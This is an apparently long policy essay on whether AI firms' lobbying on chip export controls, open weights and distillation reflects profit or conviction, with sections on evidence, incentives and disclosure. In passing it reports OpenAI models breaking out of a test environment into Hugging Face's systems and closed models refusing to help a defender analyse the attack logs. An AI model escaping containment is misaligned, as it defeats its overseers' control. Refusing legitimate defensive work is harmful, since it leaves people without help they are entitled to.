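*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on federal AI policy. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, and the study found little support for the theory that companies can capture regulators through public comments alone by overwhelming them with technical information. The study could not cover private meetings, which may matter more for export controls. BIS put the November rule on remote access into effect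 before the public could comment on it.

The same standard applies to companies that want looser rules. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry weakens regulation at the public's expense. A chipmaker that successfully lobbied to sell more chips to China could be guilty of it, as could an open-model developer that obtained an unjustified exemption. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned industry attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act.

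Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, and weak if the rule still does some good, but less than it should. The November rule exempts American-owned data centres in countries such as Malaysia, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. But BIS may also find American companies easier to supervise. If lobbying produced the exemption and easier supervision doesn't justify it, that would be evidence of weak capture, and the remedy would be to change the exemption and keep the rest of the rule.

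## What the companies have asked for, and what it cost or earned them

Every large AI company has asked Washington for rules that suit its own business, as one would expect whether or not its leaders are sincere. The most informative cases are the few where a company's stated beliefs conflict with its profits.

### Requests about chips and Chinese models

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and most of these companies replied. The table combines those replies with other positions the companies took that year.

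| Company | Main requests in 2025 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter limits on chips for China and smaller licence-free orders elsewhere | Slower Chinese competitors |
| OpenAI | Bans on some Chinese models; easier chip sales to friendly countries | Fewer competitors, more data centres abroad |
| Google | Lighter export burdens on cloud companies | Foreign cloud customers |
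| Microsoft | Looser chip limits for friendly countries; first claim on chips for American buyers | More chips where it has data centres |
| Amazon | First claim on chips for American buyers | More chips for its cloud |
| Meta | No restrictions on open models | Wide use of its Llama models |
| Nvidia | Repeal of the Diffusion Rule; permission to sell in China | Chip sales |
| Hugging Face, Allen Institute for AI | Public support for open models, including shared compute | Use of the models they host or publish |

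OpenAI's March 2025 proposals went furthest against Chinese models. The company called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, and suggested that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. It also asked the government to protect its freedom to train on copyrighted material. In February 2026 it complained to the House committee on China that DeepSeek was training on OpenAI's outputs. The copyright request and the complaint are compatible if the objection is to evading a provider's access rules, but both also suit OpenAI commercially.

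Anthropic has concentrated on compute. In Senate testimony, Tarun Chhabra (2025), its head of national security policy, argued that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute and "meaningfully lags only on compute". According to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, he said in July 2026 that the American lead was six to nine months and could have been a year to 18 months without distillation. That would mean distillation had roughly halved the lead, a much larger effect than anyone has demonstrated. After accusing Alibaba of distillation, Anthropic asked Congress to respond with export controls on compute, as Osmonbekov reports, although those controls restrict a different channel of diffusion.

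The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips before chipmakers could sell them to China. Anthropic and Microsoft supported the bill, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly told Senate staff that it did too. Nvidia opposed it, arguing that its sales to China took nothing from American customers. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill. Although Microsoft supported tighter controls in this case, it had asked the administration in February 2025 to loosen chip limits for countries such as Switzerland and India. Both changes would have given it more chips for its own data centres.

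A later bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. It cleared a House committee in January 2026 despite opposition from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser.

Companies have to disclose which issues they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each, so their lobbying totals don't show what they spent on export controls. Anthropic reported spending $720,000 on federal lobbying in 2024, Nvidia $640,000, OpenAI $1.76 million and Meta $24.4 million. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards and controls on chip exports.

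### The quarrels with Nvidia and David Sacks

In April 2025 Anthropic defended the Diffusion Rule, which Nvidia wanted repealed, and wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales". Customs officers had caught people doing both, but with tiny shipments. The later charges involving $2.5 billion worth of servers are much better evidence for Anthropic's general point about smuggling.

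In June 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie. That November, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy computing power that runs on Nvidia's chips. Two months later, at Davos, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

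Anthropic took some commercial risk by attacking Nvidia, which is both a supplier and an investor. The risk was limited because Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, and because Nvidia wanted it as a customer.

Sacks made the best-known accusation of capture. On October 14, 2025, he responded to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state AI laws that he said was hurting startups.

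Amodei answered a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to refuse service to Chinese-controlled companies, and that this had cost it significant revenue.

His answer about startups is good, because a law that binds Anthropic and exempts small companies would be a poor way to crush them. But his answer doesn't cover chip controls, which burden Chinese labs rather than American startups. Sacks showed that Anthropic had a possible motive, but he didn't identify any policy that the company had moved away from the public interest. He was a venture capitalist before he joined the government, so startups' complaints about regulation were also close to his own interests.

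### The open-weight letter of July 2026

In July 2026, as Kimi K3 and other Chinese open-weight models spread among American businesses, reports suggested that some US officials wanted to ban companies from using them. On July 24 a group of technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), asking policymakers not to restrict open weights. Microsoft organised the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Huang promoted it in his first post on X.

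The copy Nvidia published has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. By July 28 more than 50 companies had backed the letter, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026). By August 3 more than 270 had, including Amazon, but Anthropic didn't sign.

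The signatories argued that open weights let organisations use AI without paying frontier prices for every task, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They admitted that releasing weights carries risks, but argued that defenders needed models comparable to the attackers'. They also thought outside researchers could find flaws in open models that a closed provider might miss. They wanted the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". The letter never mentions Chinese models, even though the possible ban on them was the immediate issue.

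One incident that month supported the argument about defenders. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, closed frontier models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). This was a single case, and closed-model labs could fix part of the problem by giving verified defenders better access. But it showed that a defender who relies on a closed model can be blocked by another company's refusal rules during an emergency.

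Axios also observed that a company's source of income helps predict its position on open weights. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, and cloud companies can rent out machines to run anyone's model. Google and OpenAI fit the pattern less well, but both had published some open weights, and signing did not commit them to anything.

Some critics took Anthropic's absence as a sign that it wanted a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied in a July 27 post published by Anthropic that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He said his main fear was an authoritarian government building the strongest AI, and argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't prevent that. He also argued that terrorists and hackers would ignore the ban. He acknowledged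 that it would protect American AI companies from competition but said that had never been his goal.

He asked for three other measures:

- tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, and a crackdown on smuggling;
- action against industrial-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei agreed with the letter on competition, customer control, and using targeted rules to deal with distillation. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine could take years.

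The public record gives his denial some support, since none of Anthropic's published proposals includes a ban. OpenAI proposed banning some Chinese models in 2025, yet it signed the letter without attracting the same suspicion. Its proposal was about security risks from China and did not object to open weights as such, but it was closer to the ban under discussion than anything Anthropic had published.

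Amodei's third measure could still affect open models most. The provider of a closed model can pass a safety test partly by filtering requests and checking accounts. Testers of an open-weight model would have to assume that some users will remove its safeguards, so the most capable open models might fail. Amodei wants testing to determine whether they do, and he points to research on making open models safer. But he also thinks testing has to be global to work. If China didn't join, the US government could let American businesses use untested Chinese models, which would disadvantage American developers who had to pass the tests. Or it could bar those models, which would come close to the ban he rejects.

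The accusation returned in November, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation" and of using its reputation for safety to win investors and employees. It doesn't identify the regulation. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists Nobel and Turing prize winners among the signatories, along with Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf. Some signatories have rival businesses. Others want much stricter limits on AI than Anthropic does, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that also signed, objects mainly to Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can improve itself. Those signatories are unlikely to be motivated by a wish for weaker rules.

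### Profit and conviction

Profit and conviction predict the most different conduct when a company takes on a cost that it could have avoided.

#### Chinese-owned customers

The best evidence that a lab is acting from conviction is Anthropic's refusal, since September 2025, to serve companies under majority Chinese ownership. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times at the time that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei later put the figure at several hundred million. Neither explained how they reached their figure or said clearly what period it covered, and nobody outside the company can check either estimate.

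Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.585 billion, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). If the lost revenue was $300 million a year, then

$300 million / $4.585 billion = 6.5%

The lost revenue has probably grown since. Huxiu also reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. If the excluded companies had grown as fast, they would now be paying Anthropic about $2.7 billion a year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, so the lost revenue would equal about 4% of that. This estimate is rough because the excluded firms may not resemble the average customer, and some may have kept using Claude through resellers.

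A company interested only in the next quarter's profits wouldn't have adopted this ownership rule, but one that looked further ahead might have, because the affected customers could use Claude to train competitors and the rule made the company look trustworthy in Washington. OpenAI and Google faced the same threat from distillation, yet had not adopted a comparable rule when Amodei made his claim. That gives some support to the view that Anthropic acted out of conviction, or at least believed that a reputation for caution would benefit it more than its rivals.

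Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong could not buy shares in Anthropic's public offering. Several banks refused their orders because of American arms-trade rules. Investors wanted about six times as many shares as were for sale, so turning some of them away probably cost the company little.

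#### The June order

When the government applied export controls to Anthropic's own models in June 2026, the company obeyed but sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that the company called the flaws minor and said rival models could find the same information without users having to bypass their safeguards. Dozens of security executives made a similar argument in a public letter.

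A company protecting its profits would clearly resist the order. Anthropic had just applied confidentially to sell shares, and Fortune (2026) thought the order could make investors less enthusiastic. Thorbecke (2026), in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, argued that Chinese labs could now sell themselves as more reliable as well as cheaper. But someone who sincerely favours restricting dangerous technology could also oppose an order that seemed to rest on a mistake. If Anthropic defended OpenAI against an order with equally weak grounds, that would be better evidence of principle, but no such case has arisen.

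Amazon's part in the episode shows how a profit motive can be used to explain opposite choices. Its researchers found the weakness, and Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI* relays a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. Amazon sells rival models, which gave it a reason to report the flaw. But it had also put about $8 billion into Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, so it had a reason to keep quiet, and critics could have blamed that investment if it had.

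#### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance was riskier than anything it has done on export policy. It lost government customers, and by June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The refusal is therefore stronger evidence than its export positions that the company will sometimes accept losses for its beliefs. But Semafor noted that most of its fights with the White House had improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire, and its willingness to lose money over autonomous weapons doesn't prove that its views on chips are equally free of self-interest.

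#### Nvidia's lost sales

Nvidia had sales of about $17 billion in China, or 13% of its revenue, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. The controls later closed much of that market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that America will be stronger if developers around the world, including Chinese ones, build on American chips. He may well believe this, but Nvidia also has a commercial interest in making the argument.

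Nvidia's losses can't show how strongly it holds this view, because the government imposed them. Anthropic at least chose to give up its Chinese-owned customers. Comparable evidence for Nvidia would be a case in which it turned down a lawful, profitable sale on security grounds or asked for a rule that cost it money. Its public campaigns on chips and open weights include no such case.

#### Changes of position

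Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was unusually frank about the company's commercial interests. In July 2024 he said Meta could afford to publish its models because selling access to them wasn't its business. A year later, as Meta spent heavily on a new laboratory to pursue superintelligence, he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. He gave safety as the reason, but the change seems to have followed the company's plans. Meta still signed the letter of July 2026.

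Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, and it published the weights of two models that August. Altman made the statement just after DeepSeek had shown how popular an open-weight model could be, so the change may have been a response to competition, a sincere change of mind, or both.

Anthropic has been more consistent on chips. Amodei called for strict controls before Nvidia invested in his company, and he kept doing so afterwards. This consistency would be stronger evidence of conviction if Anthropic's interests had changed, but it has sold closed models and benefited from slower Chinese competitors throughout this period. It did change its position on safety in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause alone and cited competition as a reason. That suggests there is a limit to how far it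 will follow its convictions when doing so means falling behind.

So Anthropic's support for chip controls, by itself, says almost nothing about its motives.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the factual statements are more reliable than those in a blog post. The list of risks is less informative because lawyers tend to include everything that could conceivably go wrong.

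*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reviews Anthropic's disclosures about China. Anthropic warned investors that copying and distillation could make its products less distinctive and let competitors launch cheaper ones. It also mentioned the loss of its safety controls and the danger to national security, as it does when addressing Congress. The warning to investors confirms that Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, although Amodei's July post didn't mention that interest.

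The prospectus describes export controls as a risk to Anthropic too. According to Zhou, the company told investors that limits on chip exports had already affected how chips were distributed around the world, and that further changes could alter the price of its computing power. It also warned that the government might restrict its models again, for longer than in June. Anthropic disclosed that its export compliance hadn't always worked and that it had voluntarily reported some violations.

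It also warned that stricter regulation in Western countries could let competitors elsewhere move faster. Amodei was publicly asking for mandatory testing at the time, so he was supporting a kind of rule that his company described to investors as a threat. That is modest evidence of conviction, though a profit-seeking company might also accept such a rule if it burdened rivals more.

Chinese competition worried investors. Lü (2026) reports in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* that before the IPO they pressed Anthropic about its relations with the US government and about Chinese open models. The IPO expert Jay Ritter told Osmonbekov that the Alibaba allegations could make Anthropic look strategically important, but that doubts about its future profits would probably matter more. If he was right, publicising distillation was a risky way to raise the share price.

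Lü suspects that Anthropic's warnings about its own models are partly a sales pitch to investors. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks that in its prospectus the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it would sound like a normal business (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The company did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). But if fear were its main selling point, it would probably have emphasized the danger more.

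Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion in November at $83 a share, above the initial range of $70 to $78, according to *Anthropic’s record $81.3 billion IPO triggers public doubts over safety* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times. We can't tell from the price how much the restrictions on Chinese labs were worth to Anthropic, because investors were also paying for its rapid growth.

Anthropic's new shareholders will have limited power to make it put profit first. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. The founders can therefore accept losses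 for the sake of their beliefs more easily than most executives can. But they also own a great deal of ordinary stock, and the company has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute, which it can pay for only if its revenue keeps growing.

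## What a speaker's motive says about a claim

Nobody outside a company can be sure whether profit or conviction drives its support for a rule, but governments still have to decide how far to believe what it tells them. They would be wrong to reject a claim just because the company making it profits from it, since a lab that gains from chip controls may also be right about smuggling. They would also be wrong to read the lab's report as though it came from a scientist with nothing at stake.

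### Arguments and testimony

Philosophers call the first mistake the circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies find that their pollution is within the legal limit. The studies may be sound even though they suit the owners. A critic who wants to reject them has to find a fault in the measurements or the method.

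The owners' interest matters more if they announce that their pollution is legal without publishing a study, because readers then have only their word to go on. The textbook chapter *Fallacies of relevance* likewise distinguishes an argument, which can be judged on its own, from testimony, which depends on the witness. A lawyer who brings up a witness's past may therefore be making a fair point.

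Amodei's case that a lead over China would give American labs time for safety work is an argument, so anyone can examine its premises, and its strength doesn't depend on who makes it. Anthropic's statement that it identified three Chinese labs with "high confidence" is testimony, because it rests on records the company hasn't published. Many policy papers combine the two by reasoning from a count that only the company could make. The company's motive then matters when judging the count, but not when judging the reasoning.

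Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, denies that attacking the speaker is a fallacy and argues that people who do it are seldom trying to prove the speaker's claim false. One example is a letter to a Canadian newspaper about the actress Brigitte Bardot, who had called for an end to the seal hunt. The writer listed her French convictions for inciting hatred. According to press reports, Bardot had offered no arguments, and people paid attention mainly because she was famous, so Hitchcock considers her standing a fair target. The writer was an executive of the Fur Council of Canada and had an obvious interest of his own, but readers could look up the convictions without having to trust him.

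According to Scientific American, the philosopher Douglas Walton holds that ad hominem attacks are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when they bear on the point at issue. Even when a company's profit from a claim is relevant, it doesn't show that the claim is false. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious bias can make an irrelevant attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant.

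### How much to discount

Bayes' rule describes how far new evidence should change a belief. For a published claim, it says

odds after publication = odds before × P(publish if true) / P(publish if false)

where P stands for probability. The fraction compares how likely the source was to publish the claim if it is true with how likely it was to publish it if it is false.

Suppose a reader starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a claim is true. An interested party would publish it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Then

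1 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 3

The odds are now 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A disinterested party is less eager to publish anything, so its probability of publishing the claim might be 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The fraction is then 10, which raises the reader's belief to 10/11, or about 91%.

| Source | Publishes if true | Publishes if false | Belief after publication | Belief after silence |
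|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Disinterested | 0.5 | 0.05 | 91% | 34% |

A report from an interested party is still evidence, though weaker than one from a disinterested party. But an interested party's silence is stronger evidence than a disinterested party's, if it is known to have looked into the question. A company that wants to announce a finding, has searched for it and says nothing probably didn't find it.

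How likely the claim seemed beforehand also matters. If it seemed 10% likely, a report from the interested party raises that to 25%, while a report from the disinterested party raises it to 53%. So an extraordinary accusation from a company that benefits from it needs more support than a routine one.

People are most believable when they say something that hurts them. Suppose a chief executive has a 20% chance of admitting to copying a rival if it happened and a 1% chance if it didn't. Such an admission is unlikely either way, but it would multiply the odds that the copying happened by 20, raising a 50% probability to about 95%.

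If a second source reports the same thing, the reader can multiply the odds again. Together, the two sources in the table would give odds of 30 to 1, or 97%. This works only if the second source would not repeat the first one's mistake. Two labs that rely on the same data, or that profit from the same conclusion, provide less evidence than two unrelated labs.

These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody can measure them for a real company. But the example suggests asking how likely the company was to publish the claim if it were false. If the risk of exposure cut that probability from 0.3 to 0.09 for the interested party, its report would be as strong as evidence as the disinterested party's, even though its motive was unchanged.

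### True findings chosen because they help

A company can mislead people without publishing anything false. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart in which one model costs less over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the customer doesn't know which other charts the salesman could have shown.

Selective reporting can weaken evidence as much as lying does. Suppose a lab tests whether a rival's model is unsafe, and an unsafe model fails each test with probability 0.6 while a safe one fails with probability 0.2. If the lab runs one test and the model fails, the odds that it is unsafe triple, which raises the probability from 50% to 75%.

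Now suppose the lab runs ten tests and publishes a single failure if it finds any. The chance of at least one failure is

unsafe model: 1 − 0.4^10 = 0.9999

safe model: 1 − 0.8^10 = 0.893

The fraction is only 1.12, so belief should rise from 50% to 53%. A reader who doesn't know about the other nine tests will be far too confident, and rechecking the published test won't reveal the problem, because the failure is real in both cases. If the lab had published all ten results and six were failures, belief should have risen to about 98%, so the full record can make a much stronger case than the best example from it.

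### What economists have proved

Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from a speaker with something to gain. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of this research into two groups. In one, speakers can hide facts but can't lie. In the other, known as cheap talk, they can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it.

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that a biased speaker in a cheap-talk model in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. Suppose an AI model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the lab knows it. An official wants to set a rule's strictness equal to the danger. The lab wants the rule 0.1 stricter, because it also burdens the lab's rivals. If the official believed exact figures, the lab would add 0.1 to each.

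The lab can still credibly say whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The official responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A lab whose model has a danger of exactly 0.3 would like a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below that point the lab does better by saying "low", and above it by saying "high", so it has no reason to lie. In general the cutoff is

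cutoff = 1/2 − 2b

where b is how much stricter the lab wants the rule to be than the official does. When b reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero and the lab's words are worthless. In the example, "low" covers a range of 0.3 and "high" a range of 0.7, so a lab that favours strict rules conveys more when it plays a danger down.

Real companies usually risk something by lying, such as losing customers or being sued, so their statements are seldom pure cheap talk. A vague warning that a model could be dangerous comes close, because it is hard to prove wrong.

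The results are much more hopeful when speakers can't lie. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this case in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman may conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant.

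Suppose a safety test can give a score of 20, 40, 60 or 80, each equally likely, and buyers know that the lab has run it. If buyers assumed that silent labs averaged 50, labs with 60 or 80 would publish. The silent labs would then be those with 20 or 40, which average 30, so labs with 40 would publish too. Only labs with 20 would stay silent, so buyers can infer a silent lab's score.

This depends on buyers being able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom calls an extreme form of verification. Outsiders rarely know how many incidents a security team has investigated, so a company that is silent about some kind of attack may be hiding something or may have found nothing. Milgrom suggested studying sellers whose amount of information is unknown, but didn't do so in that paper.

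He did study a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. Similarly, if a lab publishes the five most alarming conversations out of 500, readers should assume that the other 495 are no more alarming than the mildest of the five, but they can do this only if they know that there were 500.

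Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested speakers brings out the truth when the facts they present can be verified. They found that a well-informed and suitably suspicious decision-maker may not need competition to learn the truth. Competition isn't generally enough for a decision-maker who is naive or poorly informed. It helps most when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has a reason to reveal what the other conceals.

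Anthropic and Nvidia come close to that condition on chip controls, where each gains from facts that hurt the other's case. The condition is harder to meet on distillation, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all benefit from similar restrictions and so have little reason to correct one another. The accused Chinese labs have the opposite interest, but they would have to open their training records to refute the charge, and those records might confirm it. Officials who cannot verify either side's facts may just hear two conflicting stories.

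### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine has the best data on how sponsors affect findings, because most clinical trial reports declare who paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in sponsored studies.

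| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 studies without company sponsorship favoured the product, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Even if bias explained the whole difference, it would account for only about a fifth of the favourable sponsored results (0.27/1.27 = 21%). Ignoring every company study would therefore discard a lot of good evidence. The result on harms is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

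The sponsored studies did no worse on most standard quality checks, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. Cochrane concluded that there is an industry bias that those checks can't explain. For instance, a company could run a flawless trial that compares its drug with a weak alternative. Part of the difference in results may also arise because companies mainly fund trials they expect to succeed.

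Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, for example, reviewed animal research on cholesterol drugs. The studies without industry money found larger benefits, yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others. So it is safer to rely on an interested party's numbers than on its summary of them. Academics also have interests, such as publishing exciting results, which may have contributed to the larger estimates in the other studies. A drug company may want accurate animal studies more than academics do, since it would have to pay for any human trials that failed.

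Bias is also hard to measure when nearly every study is favourable. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials paid for entirely by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials are a selected group, because trials of drugs that fail usually attract less attention.

### What commercial threat reports leave out

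Cybersecurity firms publish reports on hacking groups partly to win customers, so these reports resemble AI companies' disclosures more than drug trials do. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 629 reports by such firms and 71 by independent research centres, all from 2009 to 2018. They wanted to find out how often the firms covered attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and non-profit groups, which can rarely afford expensive protection.

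Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports, or 13%, discussed attacks on civil society, and 22 made them the main subject. Just eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. When the firms reported attacks on civil society and named a government, they named China, Russia or Iran in 88% of cases. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to others, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia.

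Some of the omissions are visible in the reports themselves. Only 15 of the firms' 57 reports on APT28, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, mentioned civil society. One firm counted activists, journalists and similar groups as 36% of the targets in a 2016 campaign. A report on another group listed an internet address containing "tibetnews" among its technical evidence but never mentioned Tibetan activists.

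Maschmeyer and colleagues call these "failures of omission rather than commission". Even if every report were accurate, someone who read all 629 would get the wrong idea of who gets hacked. They acknowledge that they haven't proved that commercial motives are the cause, and that independent centres favour civil society cases. Nobody knows what share of attacks target civil society, so the 13% alone can't show how large the distortion is.

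Their study also warrants some caution, for the same reason it gives for caution about others. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, which produced some of the independent reports, and the article urges foundations to support such work. But the researchers published their dataset, so a sceptic can count the reports again.

National loyalty may also influence what firms report. *The rise of responsible behavior*, by Yoffe, Matania and Sommer, describes how Western security companies balance corporate interests against national security when they write about Western hackers. The same may be true of AI companies, so a list of distillation campaigns that names only Chinese labs is no evidence that American labs don't distil each other's models.

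### Questions to ask about a disclosure

The following questions apply equally to a lab that warns of an attack and a chipmaker that denies smuggling.

1. **What exactly does the company assert?** "This lab sent us three million requests" is a much narrower claim than "this lab's model depends on ours".
2. **What evidence is public?** Logs, test questions and methods let readers judge for themselves, while "high confidence" asks them to trust the company.
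3. **Who could check it?** Sometimes only a cloud provider, a government agency or the accused party has the necessary records.
4. **Who has checked it?** An outside team that chose its own tests counts for more than a partner that read a draft, and an agency that repeats the company's figures adds almost nothing.
5. **What did the company leave out?** The most useful missing facts are often how many cases it examined, what the unpublished ones showed, and whether its own products have the same problem.
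6. **Would the finding, if true, support the policy the company wants?** Proof that a lab opened thousands of false accounts is a good reason for stricter account checks. It takes a further argument to get from there to a limit on chips.

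## Disclosed security findings and how well they hold up

Five disclosures between November 2025 and September 2026 did much to shape the American debate about restrictions. Anthropic made three, Amazon made one, and three US government agencies made the last. The six questions just listed apply to each disclosure.

This section lists cases by how fully an outsider can confirm them, from most to least. A low rank doesn't mean a claim is false.

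| Rank | Disclosure | What outsiders can confirm | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mythos Preview's hacking skill, April 2026 | A government institute ran the model on its own tests | Flaws that nobody has repaired yet |
| 2 | The weakness in Fable 5, June 2026 | It existed, because Anthropic acknowledged it | How much danger it added |
| 3 | Distillation of Claude, February 2026 | Chinese developers do train on American models' outputs | The counts and the link to each lab |
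| 4 | The agencies' advisory, September 2026 | The same general practice | Most of the details, some of which conflict |
| 5 | The AI-run espionage campaign, November 2025 | Very little | The attack, the attackers and the AI's share of the work |

### Mythos Preview's hacking skill

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Transformer's *The Pentagon is already suffering the consequences of banning Anthropic*. This is both a general claim that the model is unusually good at hacking and a specific claim about flaws in particular programs.

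Britain's AI Security Institute could check the general claim because Anthropic gave it early access. The institute has run the same cyber tests on AI models since 2023, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

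Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos Preview did about as well as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 on easier puzzles. Its advantage was mostly in completing long attacks.

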